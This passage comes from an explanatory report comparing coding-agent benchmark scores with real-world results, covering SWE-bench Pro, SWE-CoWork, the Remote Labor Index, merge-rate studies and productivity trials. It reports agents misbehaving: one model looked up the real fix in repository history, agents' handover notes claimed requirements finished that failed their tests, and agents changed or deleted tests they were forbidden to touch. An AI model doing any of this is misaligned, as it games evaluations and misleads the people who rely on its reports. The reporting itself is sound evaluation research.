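Some of the 6.4 points may come from unfair grading. The tests still require the behaviour that the full version described, so a patch that makes a different but reasonable choice fails. This is especially likely for tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Pro's writers based their list of requirements partly on the tests, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the text before shortening it. A real user might accept the other choice or reply with a correction.

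The loss is also larger than it would be on an average benchmark problem, because all 381 tasks had unusually complete descriptions and shortening them removed more information. None of the seven models tested was among the strongest available in 2026. The strongest models might be better at working out what a user wants, but nobody seems to have run this test on them.

### Work that takes several messages

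A developer can tell a coding agent that its fix is wrong, but SWE-bench does not allow this feedback. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied how such conversations develop. They work at JetBrains, which makes code editors, and drew on 4,782 sessions in which its customers used a coding agent for everyday work.

About half of the sessions (50.9%) had a single message from the user, as in a benchmark task. A third had three or more, and these sessions contain roughly 70% of the 14,000 or so messages in the collection. The first message in a session averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, whereas the average issue in SWE-bench has 195.

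A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types of request. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, whereas these two types make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the long sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% were about how the project's own code worked. Users also asked the agent to plan a change, review code, reorganise it or run a command, and they often switched between types. Someone might ask for a feature, then ask how an existing function behaves, then ask for a review of the result.

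The labels are approximate. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on about 76% of the messages, and Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check the models' labels against. They classified 39.1% of Pro's tasks as bug fixes, while Kim and colleagues classified 56.5% that way. In both studies, though, nearly every task in Pro is one or the other.

The mix also depends on the product. Slinko and colleagues applied the same method to three public collections and got a different pattern each time. In SWE-chat, users mostly asked agents to run things and plan changes. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions with GitHub's cloud agent, reports that about half of the sessions began on an existing pull request, for instance when someone mentioned the agent in a comment or a review. In those sessions the agent has to continue a change that somebody has already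 started, while a SWE-bench agent always starts from the old code.

### What happens when a task arrives in parts

Slinko and colleagues then tested whether the form of the conversation affects the score. They used a language model to split the description of each of 700 public SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages. The language model had to keep every requirement, add none, and write each message so that the agent could act on it immediately. They gave four models the messages one at a time and graded the final code with the usual tests.

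Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost. The resolve rate went up for some models and down for others, by about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Each model made only three runs in each setting and the researchers did no significance tests, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Earlier researchers had found that revealing the requirements gradually changed performance on short, self-contained problems like those in HumanEval.

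This fits with the results from *RealSWE*. Success rates held up when the split tasks eventually gave the agent all the information in the original description, but fell when Kim and colleagues withheld information permanently. The information an agent gets therefore seems to matter more than whether it gets it all at once.

But the pilot leaves out much of what makes real conversations difficult. Its messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated user never noticed a mistake, changed their mind or answered a question. Slinko and colleagues fixed the messages so that every model would face the same task. Other benchmarks have a language model play the user, which lets the user respond to the agent, but two runs of the same task can then differ.

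In another version of the pilot, the agents also answered questions about the code. The researchers checked in advance that each question had an answer in the repository, and a language model graded the replies. The four models got between 69.8% and 83.0% right. Planning and code review are harder to add, because nobody has a reliable automatic way to judge a plan or a review.

Some newer benchmarks cover this work separately. Claude Opus 5 resolves nearly all of SWE-bench Pro's repaired public tasks, but in October 2026 it scored 63.2% on questions about a codebase, according to the leaderboards at Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site. The best score there for reorganising code was 59.1%, from GPT-6 Astra. On a test of whether agents notice missing information and ask for it, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7%. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect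 score on bug fixes and features and still fail many of a developer's other requests. The scores don't show that models are worse at answering questions than at fixing bugs, since the question set may be harder.

### Code that only a company has

SWE-bench Pro has both public tasks and private tasks from startups' own code. In the first comparison by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 resolved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5's higher public score of 41.8% comes from a separate run, and Scale has allowed some runs 50 steps and others 250. Comparing that score with GPT-5's private result therefore exaggerates the gap, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop of more than 30 points may be exaggerated in the same way.

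For four newer models, both scores come from mini-SWE-agent, which makes the comparison fairer. These were the latest results for the benchmark of Deng and colleagues in September 2026:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

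On average, the models scored 10.2 points lower on the private tasks, so their private scores were about 82% of their public ones. With 276 private tasks, the margin of error on each difference is 6 to 7 points. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be chance, but the other three drops are too large to be explained that way.

As with the 2025 results, harder tasks may explain some of the difference. Some public scores may also be too high. In March 2026, a user of mini-SWE-agent reported that the containers for Pro's public tasks included each project's full history, with the real fix in it. Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the fix in 21% of a sample of 100 tasks. Scale has not said whether the runs in the table came before or after the developers dealt with this.

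Scores on private code rose from 17.8% for the best model in the first comparison to 51.5% a year later. But the models that now resolve about 99% of the repaired public tasks have no published score on the private ones, so it is unclear whether they still do worse on private code.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a small study by the company Specific Labs that is unrelated to *RealSWE*, did test some of the newest models on private code. Its ten tasks came from business software that the company had licensed. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra was second with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

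Ten tasks are far too few for a reliable ranking, even with eight attempts at each. If a model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, the 95% margin of error at 38.8% would be

1.96 × √(0.388 × 0.612 / 10) ≈ 0.30

or 30 points either way. Specific Labs also chose the tasks itself, and outsiders can't check most of them for faults.

In its published example, invoices from a billing service are coming out without tax, and the agent has to fix this before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service for each buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever method the business uses. The request is about 170 words long and describes the correct behaviour in detail, unlike the one-line prompts in SWE-chat. The task is hard because of the company's rules and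 the number of systems that have to work together.

### How much of the gap do these differences explain?

The measured effects allow a rough estimate. Models kept about 86% of their successes when the wording was realistic, and about 82% when the code was private. If the two losses are independent, a system that scores 60% on public tasks would score

60 × 0.86 × 0.82 ≈ 42%

on briefly worded tasks in private code. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and both may be too pessimistic, because some of the first loss reflects unfair tests and some of the second may reflect harder tasks. For a developer who describes the correct behaviour, or answers when the agent asks about it, most of the first loss should disappear.

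That reduction is substantial but much too small to explain the results from Specific Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the repaired public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The usual loss on private code would lower that to about 81%, but the model scored 38.8% on the Specific Labs tasks, whose requests were not especially short. Even with a 30-point margin of error, most of the remaining gap must come from something else. Pro's repaired descriptions give the exact values and wording that the tests check, and the Specific Labs tasks involve billing rules and outside services that few bug fixes in a Python library touch.

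## How do agents fare on whole jobs and in live projects?

Part of that remaining gap probably comes from the size of the job. A SWE-bench task requires one patch, usually a few lines long, while a client or employer wants finished work that may have dozens of requirements. Agents complete a much smaller share of these larger jobs than of single fixes, although the share is growing fast. In live projects, maintainers merge many of the changes agents propose, but those changes need later fixes somewhat more often than changes written by people.

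### Freelance jobs with a price

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing website Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. Each job keeps its real price, so a model's result can also be reported as the money it would have earned. The jobs range from minor bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agent research.

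OpenAI graded the coding jobs with end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would. Experienced engineers had verified these tests three times. In the other jobs, the model acted as a manager and chose the best of several technical proposals, and its choice counted as correct if it matched the original manager's.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management jobs, earning about $403,000 in total. That total overstates the model's programming ability because it includes the management jobs, where a lucky guess can also earn money. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model resolved between 34% and 63% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold.

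### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, also used freelance work but went far beyond software, to measure how much remote work an agent can do from start to finish. Their 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories and include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The researchers left out back-end development, which means programming the parts of a website that users never see, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a browser. The index therefore provides little evidence about how well agents handle the kind of code in SWE-bench.

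Most of the projects are past jobs that the researchers bought from the freelancers who had done them. An agent gets the written brief and the input files and must produce the finished work. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, and half took longer than 11.5 hours. Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, should take less than an hour.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

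In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified at about that time were between 75% and 81%, far too high to serve as a measure of how much computer work AI could do.

Scores on the index then rose quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index's researchers score agents on 230 projects that they keep private, so a score near 41% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points is much larger than that, while the leading systems on Verified are often separated by a single task.

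The projects are still easier to grade, and probably easier to do, than much paid work. The briefs contain everything the freelancer considered necessary. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with other people, so an agent never has to ask a client what they meant or revise a first version.

### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) makes asking questions part of the job. Its 101 assignments cover 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom has certain responsibilities and knows only some of the facts. It has to find out what to build, resolve conflicting information, write the code and check it. Hidden tests then grade the result.

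*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the benchmark, describes the set-up. The agent starts with a note of just over 200 words and has eight hours. It can read a project board, documents, chat logs and old code reviews, but an average of six colleagues hold the important requirements. At the end, it writes a handover note on what it has done. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, compared with about 33 changed lines in the original SWE-bench.

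Here are the results for the three best of the 11 models:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. SWE-bench has the same rule, but most of its tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. In a larger job, a system can pass most of the tests and still not complete the assignment.

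Suppose an assignment has k requirements, and an agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

P(complete) = pᵏ

The chance falls quickly as the number of requirements grows:

| Requirements | Chance of meeting all, if p = 63% | Chance of meeting all, if p = 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 31% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% |
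| 10 | 1% | 9% |

A 63% pass rate on each requirement would thus produce the completion rates of the two leading models if each job had five or six independent requirements. Even a very reliable agent has this problem if the job is long enough. Claude Opus 5 resolves 96% of the tasks in Verified, but if a job consisted of 60 such fixes and the agent never noticed its own mistakes, it would get the whole job right only about 9% of the time (0.96⁶⁰).

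Stripe, a payments company, found a similar difference when it tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents' average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of the runs passed every required check.

### Would complete instructions have helped?

Lei and colleagues also gave two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. Each model completed exactly as many assignments as it had before, even though GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose by about 16 points, to almost 79%. By the formula above, that rise should have made GPT-6 Astra about three times as likely to complete an assignment with five requirements.

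The independence assumption must therefore be wrong. If every assignment counts equally in the average, GPT-6 Astra's 8 completed assignments contribute 100% each, and the average x over the other 93 follows from

(8 × 100 + 93 × x) / 101 = 62.9

which gives x ≈ 60%. With complete instructions, the average over 93 unfinished assignments would be about 77%. The model did substantially more of the work on them without finishing any additional ones, probably because most assignments have at least one requirement that it fails even when it knows about it.

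Some of those persistent failures could also come from faulty tests. A single test that requires an unstated detail is enough to fail an entire assignment, and a large assignment has more tests that could be faulty. SWE-bench Pro looked much harder before Scale AI repaired it. SWE-CoWork came out only in November, and nobody outside the team seems to have audited it yet. A few bad tests would affect its 63% pass rate less than its 8% completion rate.

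Other evidence does suggest that the agents are at fault, though. Lei et al. traced individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's runs. The model sent 93% of its first questions about a work item to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague asked it to wait.

Cornelißen reports that agents also failed at requirements they knew about, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of those (31%) failed their tests. Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests.

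A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and the study does not test whether people would respond the same way. A human colleague might come back with the answer unprompted or forget the question. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, so the breakdown of causes is less certain than the test results.

The best agents can score well even under a strict pass rule. *ORGWorld* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays in companies with 15 colleagues each. The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments, while new events keep changing its priorities. It passes a workday only if it completes every duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%.

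ORGWorld tests office procedures, not large programming assignments, so its scores can't be compared directly with SWE-CoWork's. But it shows that the best model can keep track of many obligations for a whole simulated day, which most models can't. Fable 5.2 also scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two leaders on SWE-CoWork. The completion rates of 7% and 8% may therefore soon be out of date, if they aren't already.

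### Why merge rates are hard to compare

Agents also contribute to software that people use. AIDev, a public dataset, collects GitHub pull requests made by five products: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It contains more than 450,000 pull requests from over 60,000 repositories, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). The merge rate, the share of pull requests that a project accepts, seems like the obvious measure of success.

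*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests with 1,130 human ones, all meant to make software faster or more efficient and collected up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the human ones, so the agents' merge rate was about three quarters of the human rate. That is better than in METR's study, where maintainers made hypothetical decisions about patches from older models, but here the agents' users could choose the task and ask for revisions.

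Projects sometimes reject pull requests for reasons other than bad code. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Alam and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons for rejection was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Projects did not merge 45.6% of the agents' performance changes. If Peralta's figure also applied to these, clear agent failures would account for only about 16% of all the agents' proposals (0.456 × 0.357).

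A merge does not always mean that a maintainer reviewed and approved the code. Duma and colleagues found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. The developer who asked an agent for a change may also have the authority to merge it, and may do so within minutes, whereas an outside contributor usually has to convince someone else to accept the work.

People also help with many of the changes credited to agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked who wrote each commit, or saved change, in 3,940 merged agent pull requests, leaving out Codex because it does not mark its commits. Only 54.1% of the pull requests consisted entirely of commits marked as an agent's. Some unmarked commits may also come from agents, but in many cases a person probably corrected or completed the work before the merge, which SWE-bench doesn't allow.

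Finally, agents and people don't attempt the same work. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agent pull requests were smaller and affected fewer parts of a project, which should make them easier to accept. Developers can also discard a poor attempt before it becomes a pull request. These differences affect the merge rate in different directions, and subtracting a number of points can't correct for them. A fair comparison would have to assign the same tasks at random to agents and people, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

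### What happens after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying only changes that projects had accepted. They took 6,774 merged agent pull requests from popular repositories in AIDev, along with 5,044 human ones, and looked for later pull requests that repaired them.

To count as a possible fix, a later pull request had to be merged into the same repository within 30 days, be labeled as a fix, and change at least one of the same files. Many such changes are unrelated to the earlier one, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 read each pair and decide whether the second change repaired something the first had introduced. A person checked a sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real.

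The direct comparison uses fewer pull requests, because the researchers needed a full 30 days of data after each merge and the same period for both groups:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests compared | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a verified fix are 0.0368 / 0.9632 = 0.038 for agents and 0.0234 / 0.9766 = 0.024 for people, so the agents' odds are about 1.6 times as high. Some projects attract both more agents and more bugs, so the researchers also compared agents and people within the same repositories and found an odds ratio of 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

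The increase is probably real, but it could be very small or more than double. It amounts to about 13 additional fixes per 1,000 merges. Both groups' true rates are probably higher, because the method misses faults that take longer than a month to appear, repairs in other files, and bugs nobody has noticed.

When an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent opened the pull request with the fix 69.6% of the time. People opened 27.4% of these pull requests, and other agents or bots opened the rest. Copilot repaired 95% of its own faulty changes, compared with 59.2% for Codex. These figures cover only who submitted the repair. A user may have noticed the bug, worked out its cause and told the agent to fix it, so people may have done more of the work than these percentages show.

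Agent pull requests with more commits before the merge were also more likely to need a fix afterwards. Among those in the same repository with a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Maintainers could take this as a reason to review pull requests with many commits more carefully.

These agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the Remote Labor Index existed, and only 130 of the 6,774 came from Claude Code. The study therefore describes the first widely used coding agents. Pull requests from newer models may need fewer fixes, but developers may also give those models harder work, which would raise the rate of fixes again.

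### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI has more recent figures on work inside a company. In November 2026, it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long a person would have needed:

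| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. But even at one of the companies best placed to use them, they failed to complete 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. They may still have saved researchers time on some of those tasks.

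OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures understate the progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that agents handle well. The figures are also the company's own estimates, and outsiders cannot rerun the tasks as they can with a public benchmark.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and in 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. The second kind of work is software engineering, where agents have their highest benchmark scores, but the code has to work within OpenAI's own large systems.

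Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because this definition includes human direction and sets no required success rate, an agent can meet it and still fail most tasks of four to eight hours when it works alone.

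## Do higher scores mean that developers get more done?

Success rates don't measure how much more a company's developers will produce, because an agent that can't finish a job alone may still save its user hours, and checking finished work can take longer than the agent saved. SWE-bench scores are meant to help people choose between models, but most experiments on productivity have compared AI with no AI. In the most careful of these, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers slower, though they have probably made developers faster since. The largest study comparing models found no clear increase in merged work after developers moved to a higher-scoring one. A small experiment found a big gain in speed, but it tested only one task.

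### Where the time goes

Suppose a developer hands a task to an agent and does it by hand if the result is unusable. Writing the request takes a minutes, waiting takes w, checking the result takes c, and doing the task by hand takes h. If the chance of a usable result is p, then

expected time = a + w + c + (1 − p) × h

A developer might need 60 minutes to do a task by hand, or 30 minutes to try it with an agent, with 5 for writing the request, 10 for waiting and 15 for checking the result. If the agent fails, the developer still has to do the task by hand. With an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the task therefore takes 66 minutes on average, which is longer than working without it. The average falls to 60 minutes at a 50% success rate and 48 minutes at 70%. A better model raises the success rate, but the 30 minutes stay the same unless it also works faster or writes code that is easier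 to check.

Checking AI-generated code can take up a lot of a developer's time. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which developers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub Copilot and only 14% writing new code. Copilot at that time mostly completed lines as people typed, so the shares are probably different for agents that produce a whole patch.

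Many developers now do something else while they wait, so they lose less time, but this makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

The choice of tasks may matter most. If a developer gives an agent only tasks that the old model gets right 95% of the time, a perfect model would save an average of 3 minutes per task (5% of 60 minutes), however much higher it scores on SWE-bench. Developers may also use an agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. If someone builds a small charting tool in one hour instead of ten, but would never have built it by hand, they gain only what the tool is worth to them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable").

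### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each, and had strict standards for contributions.

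Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each issue. This order matters because AI could otherwise change what counts as a task, for instance by leading developers to split one change into several. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid all the developers $150 an hour.

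The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers recorded their own times, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for, which SWE-bench leaves out. The researchers used the developers' advance estimates to help correct for differences in difficulty.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that it would cut the time by almost 40%.

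At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could resolve more than 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but that did not make it useful to developers who already knew the code well and had to satisfy a demanding reviewer. In the formula, h was small for these developers, and p was probably much lower than the benchmark score.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on nine. Many of the likely causes were particular to this setting, and the researchers did not claim that AI slows down developers in general. Newcomers to a project, for example, might gain much more from AI, since they take longer to find their way around the code without it. The study also had only 16 developers, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

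### A trial that lost its comparison group

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original group. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of them smaller and newer than the projects in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the estimates in February 2026:

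| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved from a slowdown to a speedup, but both newer intervals include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

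Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

The effect on the average can be large. Suppose the new recruits held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those tasks. The average change across all their work would then be

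0.8 × (−4%) + 0.2 × (−50%) ≈ −13%

which is three times the measured speedup. These numbers are only an example, because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by turning down the trial or leaving out an unpleasant task. Developers were also less likely to finish submitted tasks when they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those.

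The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. Some participants also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, depended on whether they had used AI.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new figures are likely a lower bound on the speedup. It bases this on conversations with participants and the direction of the selection effects, and it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The selection argument is convincing up to a point, but a developer who refuses to work without AI may want to avoid tedious work rather than save time. The first trial also showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed, so the case for a speedup would be much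 stronger if it did not depend partly on what they say.

### Counting merged work

Other researchers have counted output instead of timing tasks, and most found an increase. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI tools raised measures such as lines of code, saved changes and pull requests by 14% to 51%. These studies cover far more of developers' ordinary work than METR's trials, but the counts can rise without anyone getting more done. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and a developer may divide the same change into more pull requests.

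The evidence is mixed. Hua (2026), a study of Claude users discussed below, cites research in which experienced developers' overall output did not change when Italy banned ChatGPT.

Anthropic has reported a much larger increase among its own contributors, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed what this could mean for research output. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models in the analysis imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. The gain is far less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

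### Nineteen days without Fable 5

None of this shows whether a better model helps developers more than a slightly worse one. Comparing the users of two models doesn't show this either, because people who try new models early may be better programmers, and they may save their hardest work for the strongest model.

A US export control directive in June 2026 removed some of these difficulties. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

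*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, changes people's circumstances. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

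| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the 297 developers' Claude pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | – |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

The study's main measure is the merge rate, here the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua calculated how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was with the model than without it, then subtracted the change among the Opus 4.8 users over the same days. In simplified form,

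effect = (change for Fable 5 users) − (change for Opus 4.8 users)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that applied to everyone, such as a holiday. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension. They looked similar before Fable 5 came out, with overall merge rates of 92.7% and 91.5%.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. But many pull requests in the "available" periods came from other models, partly because subscribers could use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July. For pull requests that did use Fable 5, Hua estimates an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

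Hua also studied ordinary upgrades, such as the one from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in July. The main analysis covers five upgrades between April and September, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests from the weeks before and after each release. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the one it replaced.

| Comparison | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
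| Fable 5 available or suspended | Merged within seven days | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Fable 5 available or suspended | Merged within one hour | 0.0 points | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Before and after five upgrades | Merged within seven days | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Before and after five upgrades | Had a failed automated check | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Six upgrades, compared with developers who did not switch | Pull requests merged per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

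Every interval includes zero. Developers chose when to upgrade, so this part of the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension. It does have more data and narrower intervals.

Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's study, says that adopting an agent raised the number of merged pull requests far more than the choice of model did. The study can't show this, because it compares models and has no group working without an agent. The increases of 14% to 51% in other field studies do suggest it, but they come from different developers, tools and years.

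### What the merge rate could not show

The merge rate could have risen by at most 5.5 percentage points. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 83.8% of these developers got all of theirs merged.

As with other agent pull requests, most of the merges happened without anyone else's approval. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and 90% of the sample had no approval from another account. Half of the merges came less than 30 minutes after the author opened the pull request. If a better model improves mainly by writing code that other maintainers would accept, or that needs fewer repairs later, these data would show little of the improvement.

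The merge rate also doesn't measure how long the work takes. Suppose Fable 5 lets a developer finish a pull request in one hour instead of two. The pull request gets merged either way, so the rate stays the same. The number merged per week would rise, but only if the developer used the extra hour to open another pull request.

Hua's weekly counts therefore come closer to measuring whether developers get more done, but they cover only upgrades, and the interval still includes an increase of about 10%. There is no reliable estimate for the suspension, because the control group's activity fell throughout the period for reasons related to how Hua sampled it. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model came back. These similar rates are weak evidence that the model had no effect, because only 2% of all the users' pull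 requests named Fable 5 after access returned, and even a large benefit on those would hardly have changed the total. Some of the unlabelled work may also have come from the model, however.

Missing labels limit the whole study, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Hua found that labelled and unlabelled pull requests had similar merge rates, and repeating the suspension analysis on all of the developers' work gave much the same result. One version of the suspension analysis, which weighted developers equally, found that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. No other version found a statistically significant change, so this result may be due to chance.

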